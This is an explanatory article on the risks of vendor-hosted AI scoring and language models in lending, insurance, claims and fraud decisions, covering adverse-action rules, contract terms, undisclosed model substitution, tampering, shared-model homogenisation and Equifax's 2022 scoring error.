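# Vendor-hosted AI models in credit, insurance, claims and fraud decisions: telling error from tampering

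## How a hosted model takes part in a decision

Banks and insurers use artificial-intelligence models to help decide who gets a loan, what a policy costs, which claims to pay and which card payments to stop. Often the model is vendor-hosted, meaning that another company, the vendor, runs it on its own systems. The bank or insurer (the buyer) sends in data about an applicant or a claim and gets back a score, a label or some text. The buyer acts on the answer and remains legally responsible for the decision, but it usually cannot look inside the model, so it may struggle to find out why a score is wrong. The vendor's code may contain a bug, the vendor may have switched to a cheaper model without saying so, or somebody may have altered the model on purpose.

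Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in a 2026 survey by their regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, and 53% of the high-materiality ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the third-party share at a third of use cases, up from 17% in 2022. The size of the latest rise is uncertain. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, and that most of the detailed 2026 findings rest on 105 firms.

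### From the application to the letter

More than 100 US banks and credit unions lend through Upstart, a company that has described its process at length to investors and supervisors. The account is the vendor's own, but it is detailed enough to follow one application through. Suppose an applicant wants $12,000 over five years. (She and her loan are invented; the steps are Upstart's.)

She fills in a form on Upstart's website or a lender-branded page, and Upstart's systems add data from outside sources. Her application must then meet the lender's "hard" criteria, such as a minimum credit score, a range of loan sizes and a maximum debt-to-income ratio. Upstart applies these rules before running its underwriting models. The rules account for most refusals on the platform, according to Upstart's annual report for 2024 (*Form 10-K*), so anyone looking into an odd refusal should first check whether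 an underwriting model was involved. An error in applying the lender's rules can still be the vendor's, because the vendor's software applies them.

If she passes, a risk model estimates how likely she is to default in each period of the loan. Upstart's model for personal loans uses over 2,500 variables, including her employment, education, bank transactions and how she interacted with the application form. Separate models estimate the risk that she has misstated her income or identity. A pricing model then combines the risk estimate with the lender's target return and maximum interest rate. In a letter to the company, the US consumer-finance regulator, CFPB (2020), described the product as an automated model for making underwriting and pricing decisions. By that description, the model does more than give a loan officer a number to consider.

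Other vendors supply only the number. In the notation used here, *x* is the applicant's data and *S*(*x*) is the vendor's score, in this case an estimated probability of default. The buyer chooses a cut-off *c* and approves the loan when *S*(*x*) is at or below *c*. With a cut-off of 10%, an applicant with a score of 8% gets the loan and one with a score of 12% does not. *Selling a Credit Score*, a guide to how vendors and banks test such products, adds the score from the bank's existing scorecard to the notation, so that the bank can compare the two scores on its past applications. The bank may well keep using the old score. American Banker's *Teachers Federal Credit Union joins AI-based lending trend* describes banks that keep their existing credit scores and add an AI model.

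In 2024, 91% of the loans made through Upstart needed no human involvement on the company's side. A rejected applicant gets an adverse action notice, the letter in which a US lender gives its reasons. Upstart (2024) told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a US bank supervisor, that it generates these notices by a documented procedure, although the bank is the creditor. The reasons the applicant reads may therefore come from the vendor's software. They explain the score, and the letter would be just as readable if the score were wrong.

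Several parties stand behind that letter, and one company can fill more than one of the roles:

- The data supplier, such as a credit bureau, provides facts about the applicant.
- The model developer trains the model. Upstart trained its personal-loan model on nearly 82 million repayment events.
- The host runs the computers, which in Upstart's case belong to Amazon Web Services.
- The software integrator connects the service to the buyer's own loan or claims system. Upstart offers these connections itself; elsewhere a separate firm may build them.
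- The buyer sets the criteria and the cut-off, and takes the decision.

A fault can start with any of them. It can also spread. All of Upstart's lenders use the same version of its platform with different settings, so a bad update to the shared part could reach every lender at once. Someone outside the list may bear the loss, since institutional investors bought 65% of the loans made through Upstart in 2024, by value, and the lenders kept 25%.

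### When the right answer arrives

In credit and fraud work, "positive" means that the model has flagged a likely default or fraud. A false positive is a sound applicant refused or a genuine payment blocked. A false negative is a loan that goes bad after approval, or a fraud that gets through. A stricter cut-off reduces false negatives but adds false positives. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 applicants would default. A strict cut-off that refuses 200 people might catch 35 of the 50, leaving 15 false negatives and 165 false positives. A looser one that refuses 80 might catch 25, leaving 25 false negatives and 55 false positives.

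How soon the buyer learns of a model's errors depends on what the model does. Underwriting determines whether to lend or insure, and a default may take a year to appear. Pricing sets the interest rate or the premium, and a price is judged by the return over the whole life of the contract. At the end of 2024, Upstart was still relying on forecasts for personal loans made in early 2021. It expected loans made between then and early 2024 to fall short of their target returns.

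In claims handling, a model may estimate a claim's value, or sort claims into those to pay and those that need a human adjuster. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the time between a decision and its true outcome the blind period, and puts it at months to years for insurance claims. The blind period is much shorter in fraud detection, where a model has to judge a payment more or less as it happens. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that the operator of one live system had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day. It blocked most of the rest within a week to ten days.

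Some transactions are never confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate, which makes even simple error rates hard to establish. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) explains that fraud investigators have time to check only some of the alerts, and that a fraud that raised no alert is discovered only if the customer reports it. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) describes a three-month trial of Daredevil, a payment-card check that a large app had built into its software. The app sent 12,474 suspicious transactions to the check, which blocked 4,862 and passed 7,612. Twelve of those that passed later led to chargebacks (payments reversed after a dispute), and the paper reports a false negative rate of 0.16%.

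That figure is the share of passed transactions that turned out to be fraudulent. The false negative rate usually means the share of all frauds that the check missed, and calculating it requires knowing how many of the blocked transactions were frauds. Daredevil's developers did not know this, because the app did not share its data on false positives. If we assume that all 4,862 blocked transactions were frauds, the check missed about 0.25% of all frauds; if we assume that only 100 were, it missed about 11%. In these arrangements the vendor can also lack facts that the buyer holds, as it did here.

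The gap is worse in credit, because a lender never observes whether the people it refused would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, show how this distorts both training and testing. The developer has outcomes only for applicants whom an earlier model rated as safe, and a test on those applicants overstates how well the new model will do on everyone who applies. Delay alone is less harmful. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), accuracy measured on late outcomes merely lags as long as neither the delay nor the choice of observed cases depends on the model's decision or on the outcome. The measurement becomes biased when the model's decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

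*AI-BAAM* (2025), which uses bank-statement data to score small Malaysian businesses, ran its scorecard on 264 rejected applicants, found none in the low-risk group and took this as a sign that the rejections were based on genuine risk. But the scorecard had learnt from approved applicants only, and nobody saw whether any of the 264 would have repaid, so the check seems close to circular. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data, from a sample of loans that a lender had approved at random. Upstart's *Letter to Shareholders* for 2025 reports that the company matched its past applicants to similar loans they took elsewhere, and claims an accuracy gain more than 100 times as large on loans it had not previously won. This method helps with applicants who borrowed elsewhere, but not with those whom every lender turned down.

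If a model starts to approve bad loans, for whatever reason, the buyer eventually sees the losses. If it starts to refuse good applicants, the buyer has to notice some other way, perhaps from a drop in approvals, because refused applicants have no repayment records.

### Scoring models, language models and access

The models described so far are statistical scoring models, which calculate a number from a fixed set of variables. The same version normally returns the same number for the same input, but an applicant who reapplies a month later may have a different credit file, and so a different input.

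Language models do another kind of work: they read documents and write text. Banks already use AI to match terms within loan documents, according to an accounting adviser in Thomson Reuters' *Banks are using AI to review loans* (2026), and generative AI, the broad class that includes language models, made up 56% of the AI systems in the 2026 UK survey. These models may answer the same question differently on different occasions. A language model builds its text from tokens (words or pieces of words), and it normally draws each one by a weighted lottery. If *yᵢ* is the model's raw score for token *i*, the chance of drawing that token is

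exp(*yᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*yⱼ* / *T*)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens and *T* is a setting called the temperature. As *T* falls towards zero, the whole probability moves to the highest-scoring token. In theory, then, the same prompt at temperature zero should always give the same output, as both *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) note.

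Even with its temperature set to minimise randomness, a hosted model may not give the same answer to the same input every time. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) attributes the remaining variation to hardware factors, such as the way graphics processors handle work concurrently, and adds that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature. The researchers asked GPT-5 three times to write test cases for the same 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed near 96%, but for 10 of the 43 requirements the number of valid test cases changed from run to run. Software testing is very different from lending, but the pattern is some cause for concern for lenders, because a model's average performance can stay steady while its reading of one applicant's payslip changes. The variation can also affect a scoring model that uses the language model's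 output. If the language model reads the same monthly income as $4,300 on Monday and $3,400 on Tuesday, even a perfectly repeatable scorecard will return two different scores.

Sending the same input again is one of the few checks available to a buyer with black-box access, who can only send inputs and see outputs. A buyer with white-box access can inspect the model's weights (the numbers it learnt in training) and internal computations. A buyer whose applicants arrive through the vendor's own website may have less than black-box access, unless the contract lets it submit test cases.

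Vendor documents fill part of the gap. Upstart gives its banks model documentation, the results of its monthly performance monitoring and access to a yearly validation by the consultancy Kroll. Kroll examines the code, but Upstart developed the three benchmark models used in Kroll's comparison. In the UK survey, 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI systems they had built, and 24% did so for systems they had bought.

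### Technical failure, substitution and tampering

A technical failure is a wrong output that nobody intended. It can come from code, data, design, hardware or the way the vendor serves the model. For example, a data supplier might start sending yearly income where the model expects monthly income, so every applicant would appear to earn twelve times their actual income.

In undisclosed substitution, the vendor serves a different or cheaper model than the one it sold and does not tell the buyer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists forms this can take with language models: a smaller model from the same family, a quantised copy (one that stores its numbers at lower precision), a model from another family, or a variant with extra training. The vendor may do this for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers a dishonest provider that uses the substitute for each request with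 probability ρ. A small ρ saves money while most responses still come from the model that was sold. If ρ were 5%, the substitute would process about 500 of an insurer's 10,000 claims. If the insurer sent 20 test documents, there would be a 36% chance that the substitute processed none of them.

This kind of substitution is deliberate but not an attack. The vendor wants to lower its computing bill and doesn't care which applicants pass or fail, even though some will get different answers as a result. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* also counts cases where the provider uses the wrong model by accident. Deliberate and accidental substitution may look identical from outside, but if an engineer pointed the service at the wrong file, the cause is a technical failure.

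Not every change of model is a substitution. Upstart tells shareholders that it updates its model throughout the year, and it numbers the versions. Its *2025 Access to Credit Report* uses version 25.0.1, launched in December 2025. If the contract allows an update and the vendor announces it, the buyer is getting what it agreed to, whether or not the new version is better. An honest vendor may also run the right model on a different set-up from the one a tester assumes, and *API-TAIL* warns against mistaking that for fraud.

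Tampering is an unauthorised or concealed change that an outsider, an employee or the vendor itself makes in order to alter the model's outputs. An intruder might change a fraud model so that payments to one merchant always pass. A vendor that earns a fee on each completed loan might quietly lower its risk estimates to increase approvals. This last case differs from substitution in its purpose, which is hard to infer from outputs. A vendor that swaps in an older model to save money has made a substitution, but if it makes the same swap because the older model approves more people, it has tampered, and the buyer receives the same scores in both cases.

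Carelessness can make tampering possible. Suppose a vendor's engineers all share one administrator password, and a former colleague uses it to replace the file that holds the model's weights. The altered scores are the result of tampering, even though the engineers meant no harm and sharing the password did not change any scores by itself. An investigator who finds the shared password and looks no further will record the case as a technical failure and miss the person who replaced the file.

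## Why the buyer carries a risk it cannot inspect

To find out who replaced a weights file, an investigator needs the access logs, copies of earlier versions and a record of who approved each change. The vendor holds all of these, along with the code and the training data. But the buyer has the duty to decide lawfully and explain its decisions, and it can't transfer that duty to the vendor. Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), using automated decision technology is no defence to any obligation under state or federal law, so a lender that refuses an applicant because of a corrupted score must still meet those obligations.

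Many firms have this duty for systems they only partly understand. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 46% of firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used, and 34% reported a complete one. The Bank attributed the partial understanding largely to third-party models.

### A refusal when the vendor returns only a score

The invented applicant wants to borrow $12,000 over five years. The lender's cut-off is a 10% chance of default, and the vendor estimates hers at 12%, so the lender refuses. Regulation B, the rule that implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives the lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell her its decision.

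The adverse action notice must be in writing. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it must state the action taken, the lender's name and address, the act's provisions against discrimination, and the name and address of the federal agency that oversees the lender's compliance. It must also give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can have them within 30 days if she asks within 60 days. The duty covers more than outright refusals, because BankersOnline's *Part 1002* defines adverse action to include a refusal to lend in substantially the amount, or on substantially the terms, that the applicant requested.

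The lender cannot just tell the applicant that she missed the qualifying score, because the regulation treats that reason as insufficient. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the regulator's official interpretation, requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is enough.

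The interpretation describes two ways to choose the reasons, and accepts others that give substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average. One uses the average of applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average of all applicants. In this invented example, more points are better:

| Factor | Her points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
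|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 12 | 25 | 22 |
| Debt relative to income | 20 | 28 | 34 |
| Payment history | 30 | 34 | 41 |

She falls furthest short on time in her job (13 points) when compared with applicants near the pass mark, but on debt (14 points) when compared with all applicants. Two lenders could therefore list different main reasons for the same score. If the reasons on refusal letters suddenly shift, the vendor may simply have changed its method for choosing them.

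Both methods require her points on each factor and the averages, and a lender that received only "12%" has neither. It can't use the key factors that came with her credit-bureau score instead, because under the CFPB's interpretation, disclosing those does not meet the requirement. It also can't safely guess from her file, since it might name something the model never scored. If it offers reasons on request, it will still need them when she asks.

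A loan officer's review sometimes makes a refusal easier for the lender to explain. If an applicant passes the scoring stage and the officer then refuses her, the reasons come from what the officer reviewed. But if her score is inconclusive and the officer refuses her after a review, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. A refusal under the lender's own automatic rule, such as one on past bankruptcy, is easier to explain because the lender knows which factor to name.

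In practice, the lender needs the vendor to send reason codes with every score. The lender can check that each code names a plausible factor, but it can't tell from one score and a few codes whether those factors affected the score most. If the vendor's software picks the wrong codes, the lender may break the rule without knowing it.

Sometimes the vendor sends the notice. The interpretation protects a lender from a third party's mistakes in sending notices if the lender supplied the necessary information accurately and on time, and maintains reasonable procedures to prevent violations. That wording suits a lender that knows the reasons for its decision and has someone else send them. With a hosted model, the reasons come from the vendor, so it is doubtful how far the protection would extend.

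Two CFPB circulars explicitly applied these rules to AI. Circular 2022-03 covered lenders that use complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered lenders that tick reasons on the regulator's sample form when those reasons don't match the model's. The CFPB withdrew both on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but left the regulation and its official interpretation in place. On the plain wording, a lender that ticks an inaccurate box because the form offers it would still be giving the wrong reasons.

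An applicant denied credit may learn which bureau supplied her file but not which company built the model that scored it. When a consumer report contributes to a credit denial, the lender must name the company that supplied the report, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). Regulation B does not include the model's builder in the required contents of a notice. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* explains that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires notices for adverse insurance decisions as well as credit decisions.

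### What the contract can add

Colorado's law sets a minimum for some of these relationships. It covers lending and insurance decisions but exempts specified entities to the extent that they comply with other legal obligations (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). The vendor's duties start on January 1, 2027, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay them. The state has since adopted its rules, which also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

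The act requires a vendor to describe the system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and to supply the information the buyer reasonably needs for its own notices to consumers. These duties cover only documents, so a buyer that wants to inspect the system itself must negotiate audit rights. A right to a yearly visit is little use to an insurer whose claims scores went wrong in March if the vendor deleted the logs in June. The insurer would do better with a right to inspect after an incident, plus a duty on the vendor to preserve logs and old model files as soon as the insurer reports one.

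Vendors must keep records for at least three years, including version identifiers and changelogs. Those records could show the day version 8 replaced version 7 but might not show which version scored a particular applicant that day, so the contract should require a version number with every score.

The legal minimum for **notice of model changes** is also loose. Colorado vendors must tell buyers about material updates "within a reasonable time", so notice may come after the scores have changed. An update is material if the vendor knows, or reasonably should know, that it is likely to affect the outputs materially. A vendor that switches to a quantised copy, believing the answers will stay the same, could argue that it owed no notice. A buyer can ask for a contract that requires advance notice of every change to the model or how it is served, and a period in which the old and new versions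 run side by side.

The buyer can make that comparison in a **test environment**, where it can submit reference cases without creating real applications. The test environment is useful only if it runs the same version as the live service, but a vendor that wanted to deceive the buyer could run the proper model there and a cheaper one for customers. The buyer therefore also needs permission to send some test cases through the live service.

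A warranty is a promise that the buyer can enforce. A vendor can reasonably promise that the model it serves will be the version named in the contract and will match its documentation. It has more reason to resist promising accuracy, because a recession or a change in the buyer's marketing could make a sound model less accurate. The promise about the version may be more valuable to the buyer, because serving a different version is a breach even if no one can show that applicants got worse answers.

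Even when the vendor has clearly breached the contract, **liability caps** may keep the buyer from recovering its full loss. In an invented example, a lender pays $400,000 a year in fees, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. A bad update leads the lender to approve 300 loans of $12,000 it would otherwise have refused. If a quarter of them default and the lender loses 80% of each defaulted loan, it loses $720,000 and recovers at most $400,000. The cap also does not address the effect on applicants. If the update had instead led the lender to refuse 300 good borrowers, the lender would have to prove lost profits, which contracts often exclude.

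In a case under Colorado's anti-discrimination laws, the vendor and the buyer share fault according to their relative responsibility, and a contract term that indemnifies either of them for its own discrimination is void (Holland & Knight, 2026). A vendor is not liable under this provision if the buyer used the system in a way the vendor neither intended nor contracted for. The provision does not affect other commercial terms, so a cap on losses from a software bug would still apply.

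The act also leaves both parties free to buy insurance, but some insurers are narrowing what they cover. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for US insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, for use from January 2026. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy. Verisk's exclusions probably would not apply to a conventional credit-scoring model, but Berkley's probably would. A buyer that relies on the vendor's insurance to pay a large claim should read the policy, because a small vendor without cover is unlikely to be able to pay the claim itself.

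Subcontractors weaken all of these terms, since an audit right against the vendor does not bind the cloud host or the company whose language model the vendor uses. Colorado's definition of a developer excludes a company whose component ended up in a decision system without the company's actual knowledge. If a claims vendor built its product on a general-purpose language model without the model maker's knowledge, the act would not require the maker to notify the insurer of changes. The insurer's best protection is to make the vendor name its suppliers, obtain matching rights from them and pass on their notices.

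A lender's last resort is to leave the vendor. To do so, it needs a working replacement, a period in which both services run, and its past scores, version numbers and reason codes in a usable form. If it suspects the vendor of tampering and leaves without those records, it could lose the evidence.

### Why vendors refuse access, and what buyers reply

Vendors usually object first that inspection would expose their trade secrets. The weights and code are what they sell, and a large bank might use them to build a rival. Colorado's act lets vendors protect trade secrets in their documentation, but they must tell the buyer when they withhold information it needs for its notices. The act also gives a refused consumer a right to human review where commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the act does not require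 source code or weights. A buyer can reply that it needs only this level of information in ordinary cases, and that an outside specialist can examine the code and weights in confidence. Upstart, for example, already lets Kroll examine its code.

The concern about copying extends to test access. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, reconstructed models on commercial services from their answers alone. The simplest case is a logistic regression, a common type of credit scorecard, in which the score *S* for an applicant with *d* variables satisfies

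ln(*S* / (1 − *S*)) = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d

The buyer knows the *x* values it sent and the score it got back, so each query gives one linear equation in the *d* + 1 unknown weights. With exact scores, *d* + 1 suitably varied queries are enough to find all the weights, so a 20-variable scorecard takes 21 queries. More complicated models take more effort to copy. A vendor can limit the number of queries, round the scores or forbid copying in the contract. But rounding also hides from the buyer the small shifts in scores that may be the first sign of a changed model.

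Security gives a vendor a stronger reason to refuse a download of its model than to refuse an inspection. Every extra copy of the weights is another that someone can steal, and a fraudster who understood a payment model could shape payments to pass it. Buyers can offer to inspect the model on the vendor's premises, without taking a copy. Colorado does not require disclosures that would compromise legally required fraud-prevention programmes, but that exception concerns information for consumers, so it gives the vendor no ground for withholding records from the bank.

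The hardest objection to answer is probably that inspection would expose other customers' data. A model trained on many lenders' borrowers contains information that the vendor may have no right to share. For most purposes, the buyer can use summaries of the data or test the model on its own past applicants. But a search for poisoned training data may require the individual records, and then the only realistic compromise seems to be an independent examiner who works inside the vendor's systems.

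None of these reasons explains why a vendor would withhold version numbers or the dates of changes, which reveal very little about how the model works and are often what an investigator needs first.

### Whether an injured applicant can sue the vendor

If applicants could sue vendors directly, vendors would have more reason to prevent errors and keep evidence. Two well-known US cases suggest that such suits are possible, but they concern housing and hiring, and neither has established that a vendor's model discriminated.

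In *Louis v. SafeRent*, Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, sued the tenant-screening company SafeRent after a landlord turned her down based on its score. SafeRent argued that it did not make housing decisions, but in July 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts allowed her fair-housing claim to proceed. The company settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing. It also agreed not to score voucher holders for five years unless an outside organisation had validated the score. Because of the settlement, the court never ruled on whether the score was unlawful.

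*Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that screens job applications for many employers. In July 2024 a federal court in California held that Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, could proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The court found he had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. It dismissed his separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the age-discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action.

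By analogy, a vendor that returns "refuse" looks more like an agent than one that returns "12%" and leaves the cut-off to the bank. The analogy may not hold in credit, because Regulation B has its own definition of a creditor, which includes anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions in the ordinary course of business. Neither court had to decide whether a scoring vendor meets that definition.

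Both cases also relied on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice can be unlawful because it falls more heavily on a protected group. In April 2026 the CFPB removed Regulation B's provisions supporting this theory, effective July 21, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). Under the new comment quoted in National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a neutral criterion violates the act only if it functions as a proxy that someone designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging people based on protected characteristics. An applicant would then need evidence of what the designers intended, which is most likely to be in the vendor's files.

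The position could change again. Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) lists a lawsuit against the revised rule and reports that Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions. Colorado's act expressly allows discrimination claims against vendors under existing state law, but it gives individuals no new right to sue, and only the attorney general can enforce its rules on documentation and notices. The lender remains the more obvious defendant when a borrower is harmed by an ordinary bug and no discrimination is involved.

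### When many lenders use the same model

The risk grows when many buyers depend on the same few vendors. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022. That share is based on mentions, not decisions, so it is only a rough guide to how many applicants meet the same model twice. A shared supplier can spread a fault, as the credit bureau Equifax did with a scoring error in 2022.

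When lenders share a model, an applicant wrongly refused by one may gain nothing by trying another. Suppose each lender wrongly refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that five lenders refuse the same good applicant is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, data and cut-off, the chance is 1 in 10. Upstart's lenders fall somewhere in between, since they share a platform but set their own criteria.

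Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenisation, meaning the extent to which the same people or groups get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the observed rate at which all the models fail the same person by the rate expected if the models failed independently. In the five-lender example, the ratio would be 10,000. On standard fairness datasets, they found that sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. A lender that compares approval rates by race or sex could therefore miss much of the effect. Results were mixed for models adapted from a common foundation model (a large general-purpose model), and how the models were adapted made a significant difference.

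Sharing a model can do harm even when the model is good and nothing has gone wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternative for each one alone. Roughly, when firms make separate, imperfect judgements, a good candidate whom one firm overlooks still has a chance with the next, whereas firms that share a ranking repeat the same oversight. The proof shows that this can happen, but how far it applies to lending depends on how lenders compete for borrowers.

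*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems across 11 datasets of text, images and speech. It found that some people's inputs were misclassified by every available model. When one vendor's model improved, this mostly helped people whom another model already classified correctly.

The problem extends to language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make the same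 errors, but so did the larger and more accurate models from different companies.

None of these studies followed real borrowers from lender to lender, so the number of people a shared model shuts out of credit is unknown. A buyer might send doubtful documents to a second vendor's language model as a precaution, and the 2025 results bear on how well that works. If both models read a payslip the same way, the buyer has some evidence that the first vendor's service is working properly, but much weaker evidence that the reading is right.

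## How vendor models fail without an attacker

A hosted model can go wrong because its vendor releases faulty code, changes the version, lets buyers use it on people unlike those in its training data, or trains it to predict the wrong thing. The computers that run it can also fail, and a buyer's staff can let any of these errors through by trusting the score. Each cause leaves a different trace in the buyer's records.

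### Faulty deployment: Equifax in 2022

Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sells credit reports and scores to lenders. In 2022 it still ran some scoring models on an old system, the Online Model Server. On March 17 it changed the code on that server. According to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), the change put "test code" into the live service, and some models began to calculate from a fixed date instead of the current one.

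To produce a credit score, software turns the credit report into attributes, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account or the number of credit inquiries in the past month, and a model turns the attributes into a score. Both attributes depend on today's date. Suppose, as an invented example, that the software instead used a fixed date from a year ago. If the applicant's oldest account was opened three years ago, it would count as two years old, which would probably lower the score. An inquiry from a loan application last week would fall after the fixed date and might be left out of the count, which could raise the score.

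The credit reports stayed correct throughout. But Equifax also sold the attributes to lenders that calculate their own scores, so a lender's model could produce wrong scores even though nobody at the lender had changed it.

The published end dates differ by two days. Equifax (2022) first gave April 6 as the date of the fix. The CFPB and Equifax's later statement in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026) both give April 8. Perhaps the company installed the fix on the 6th and completed it on the 8th, but none of these accounts explains the gap. A lender that rescored applications only up to April 6 could have missed some wrong scores.

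Neither the CFPB's account nor Equifax's 2022 statements explain how the company found the error. Three members of Congress asked Equifax that question in a letter on August 4, 2022 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2022).

Lenders did not know about the error for two months, until roughly six weeks after the fix. SharperLending, a mortgage-software firm, told its customers in a notice dated May 19, *Equifax OMS Issue Remediated* (2022). A week later, National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022) cited an unnamed industry source who said the first notices to lenders went out at about the same time as SharperLending's. On June 1, Fannie Mae reminded lenders in *Equifax Coding Error* (2022) that they had to correct any wrong credit data behind the loans they sold to it. Lenders had this duty even though they had not made the error.

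Equifax was not notifying borrowers at that stage. The story reached a wider public on August 2, when the Wall Street Journal named JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo and Ally Financial among the lenders that had received wrong scores (Singhal, 2022, *Equifax provided inaccurate credit scores for millions of consumers seeking loans*). Two days later, Equifax (2022) advised people who thought the error had affected them to contact their lender, and said it had been sending lenders corrected scores.

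The published counts range from 139,000 people to about 4 million, mostly because they measure different things:

| Count | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 139,000 people | Score at least 25 points too low | CFPB |
| Fewer than 300,000 people | Score wrong by at least 25 points | Equifax |
| More than 600,000 people | Score at least 10 points too low | CFPB |
| About 4 million people | Members of the proposed settlement class | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
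| About 12% of scores | Scores the error may have affected | Fannie Mae |

Equifax's count of "shifts" includes scores that were too high. If that count and the CFPB's 139,000 come from the same analysis, up to about 160,000 people may have had scores at least 25 points too high. Some of them may have received loans that lenders would otherwise have refused.

The 12% is a share of scores, and one person can have several. National Mortgage Professional's source said that less than 9% of mortgage scores moved by 10 points or less, less than 3% by 11 to 20 points, and less than 1% by more than 20.

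The figure of 4 million is the easiest to misread. *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action* (2026), from the plaintiffs' law firm DiCello Levitt, describes 4 million people with lowered scores. But under the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), the class includes everyone for whom Equifax reported a score or attribute that differed at all from the correct one. Most of the 4 million must therefore have had a score drop of less than 10 points, a score increase, or a change only in an attribute.

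It is also unclear how many lending decisions changed. Equifax said only a small number of people may have received a different decision, which could be consistent with the CFPB's finding that thousands may have been offered worse terms.

The CFPB's order of January 17, 2025 imposed a $15 million penalty, which also covers Equifax's failures in handling consumers' disputes (CFPB's *Equifax, Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*). Equifax neither admitted nor denied the findings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay $100 million to settle the class action, again without admitting liability. The judge gave preliminary approval on August 17 and will consider final approval on January 22, 2027. The plaintiffs estimate payments of $95 to $280 per valid claim, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Equifax credit score settlement claims are due Dec. 28* (2026). Shared among all 4 million people, the fund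 would pay $25 each before costs, so payments that large are possible only if most of them do not claim.

A lender looking only at averages could easily have missed the error. According to the lawmakers' letter, one big bank reported wrong scores for 18% of its applicants, with an average swing of 8 points. Even if every error had gone in the same direction, the bank's average score would have moved by less than 1.5 points. Other checks would have shown the error more clearly. A mortgage lender that buys scores from several bureaus could have seen some of Equifax's scores move away from the others on March 17. A lender that held the credit report could have calculated the age of the oldest account and found that it did not match the attribute.

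Another Equifax coding error the same month duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 consumer files. Equifax corrected the code on April 12 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. After an error like this, a lender can't assume that scores are right as soon as the code is fixed, because the bad records remain.

### A new version that nobody announced

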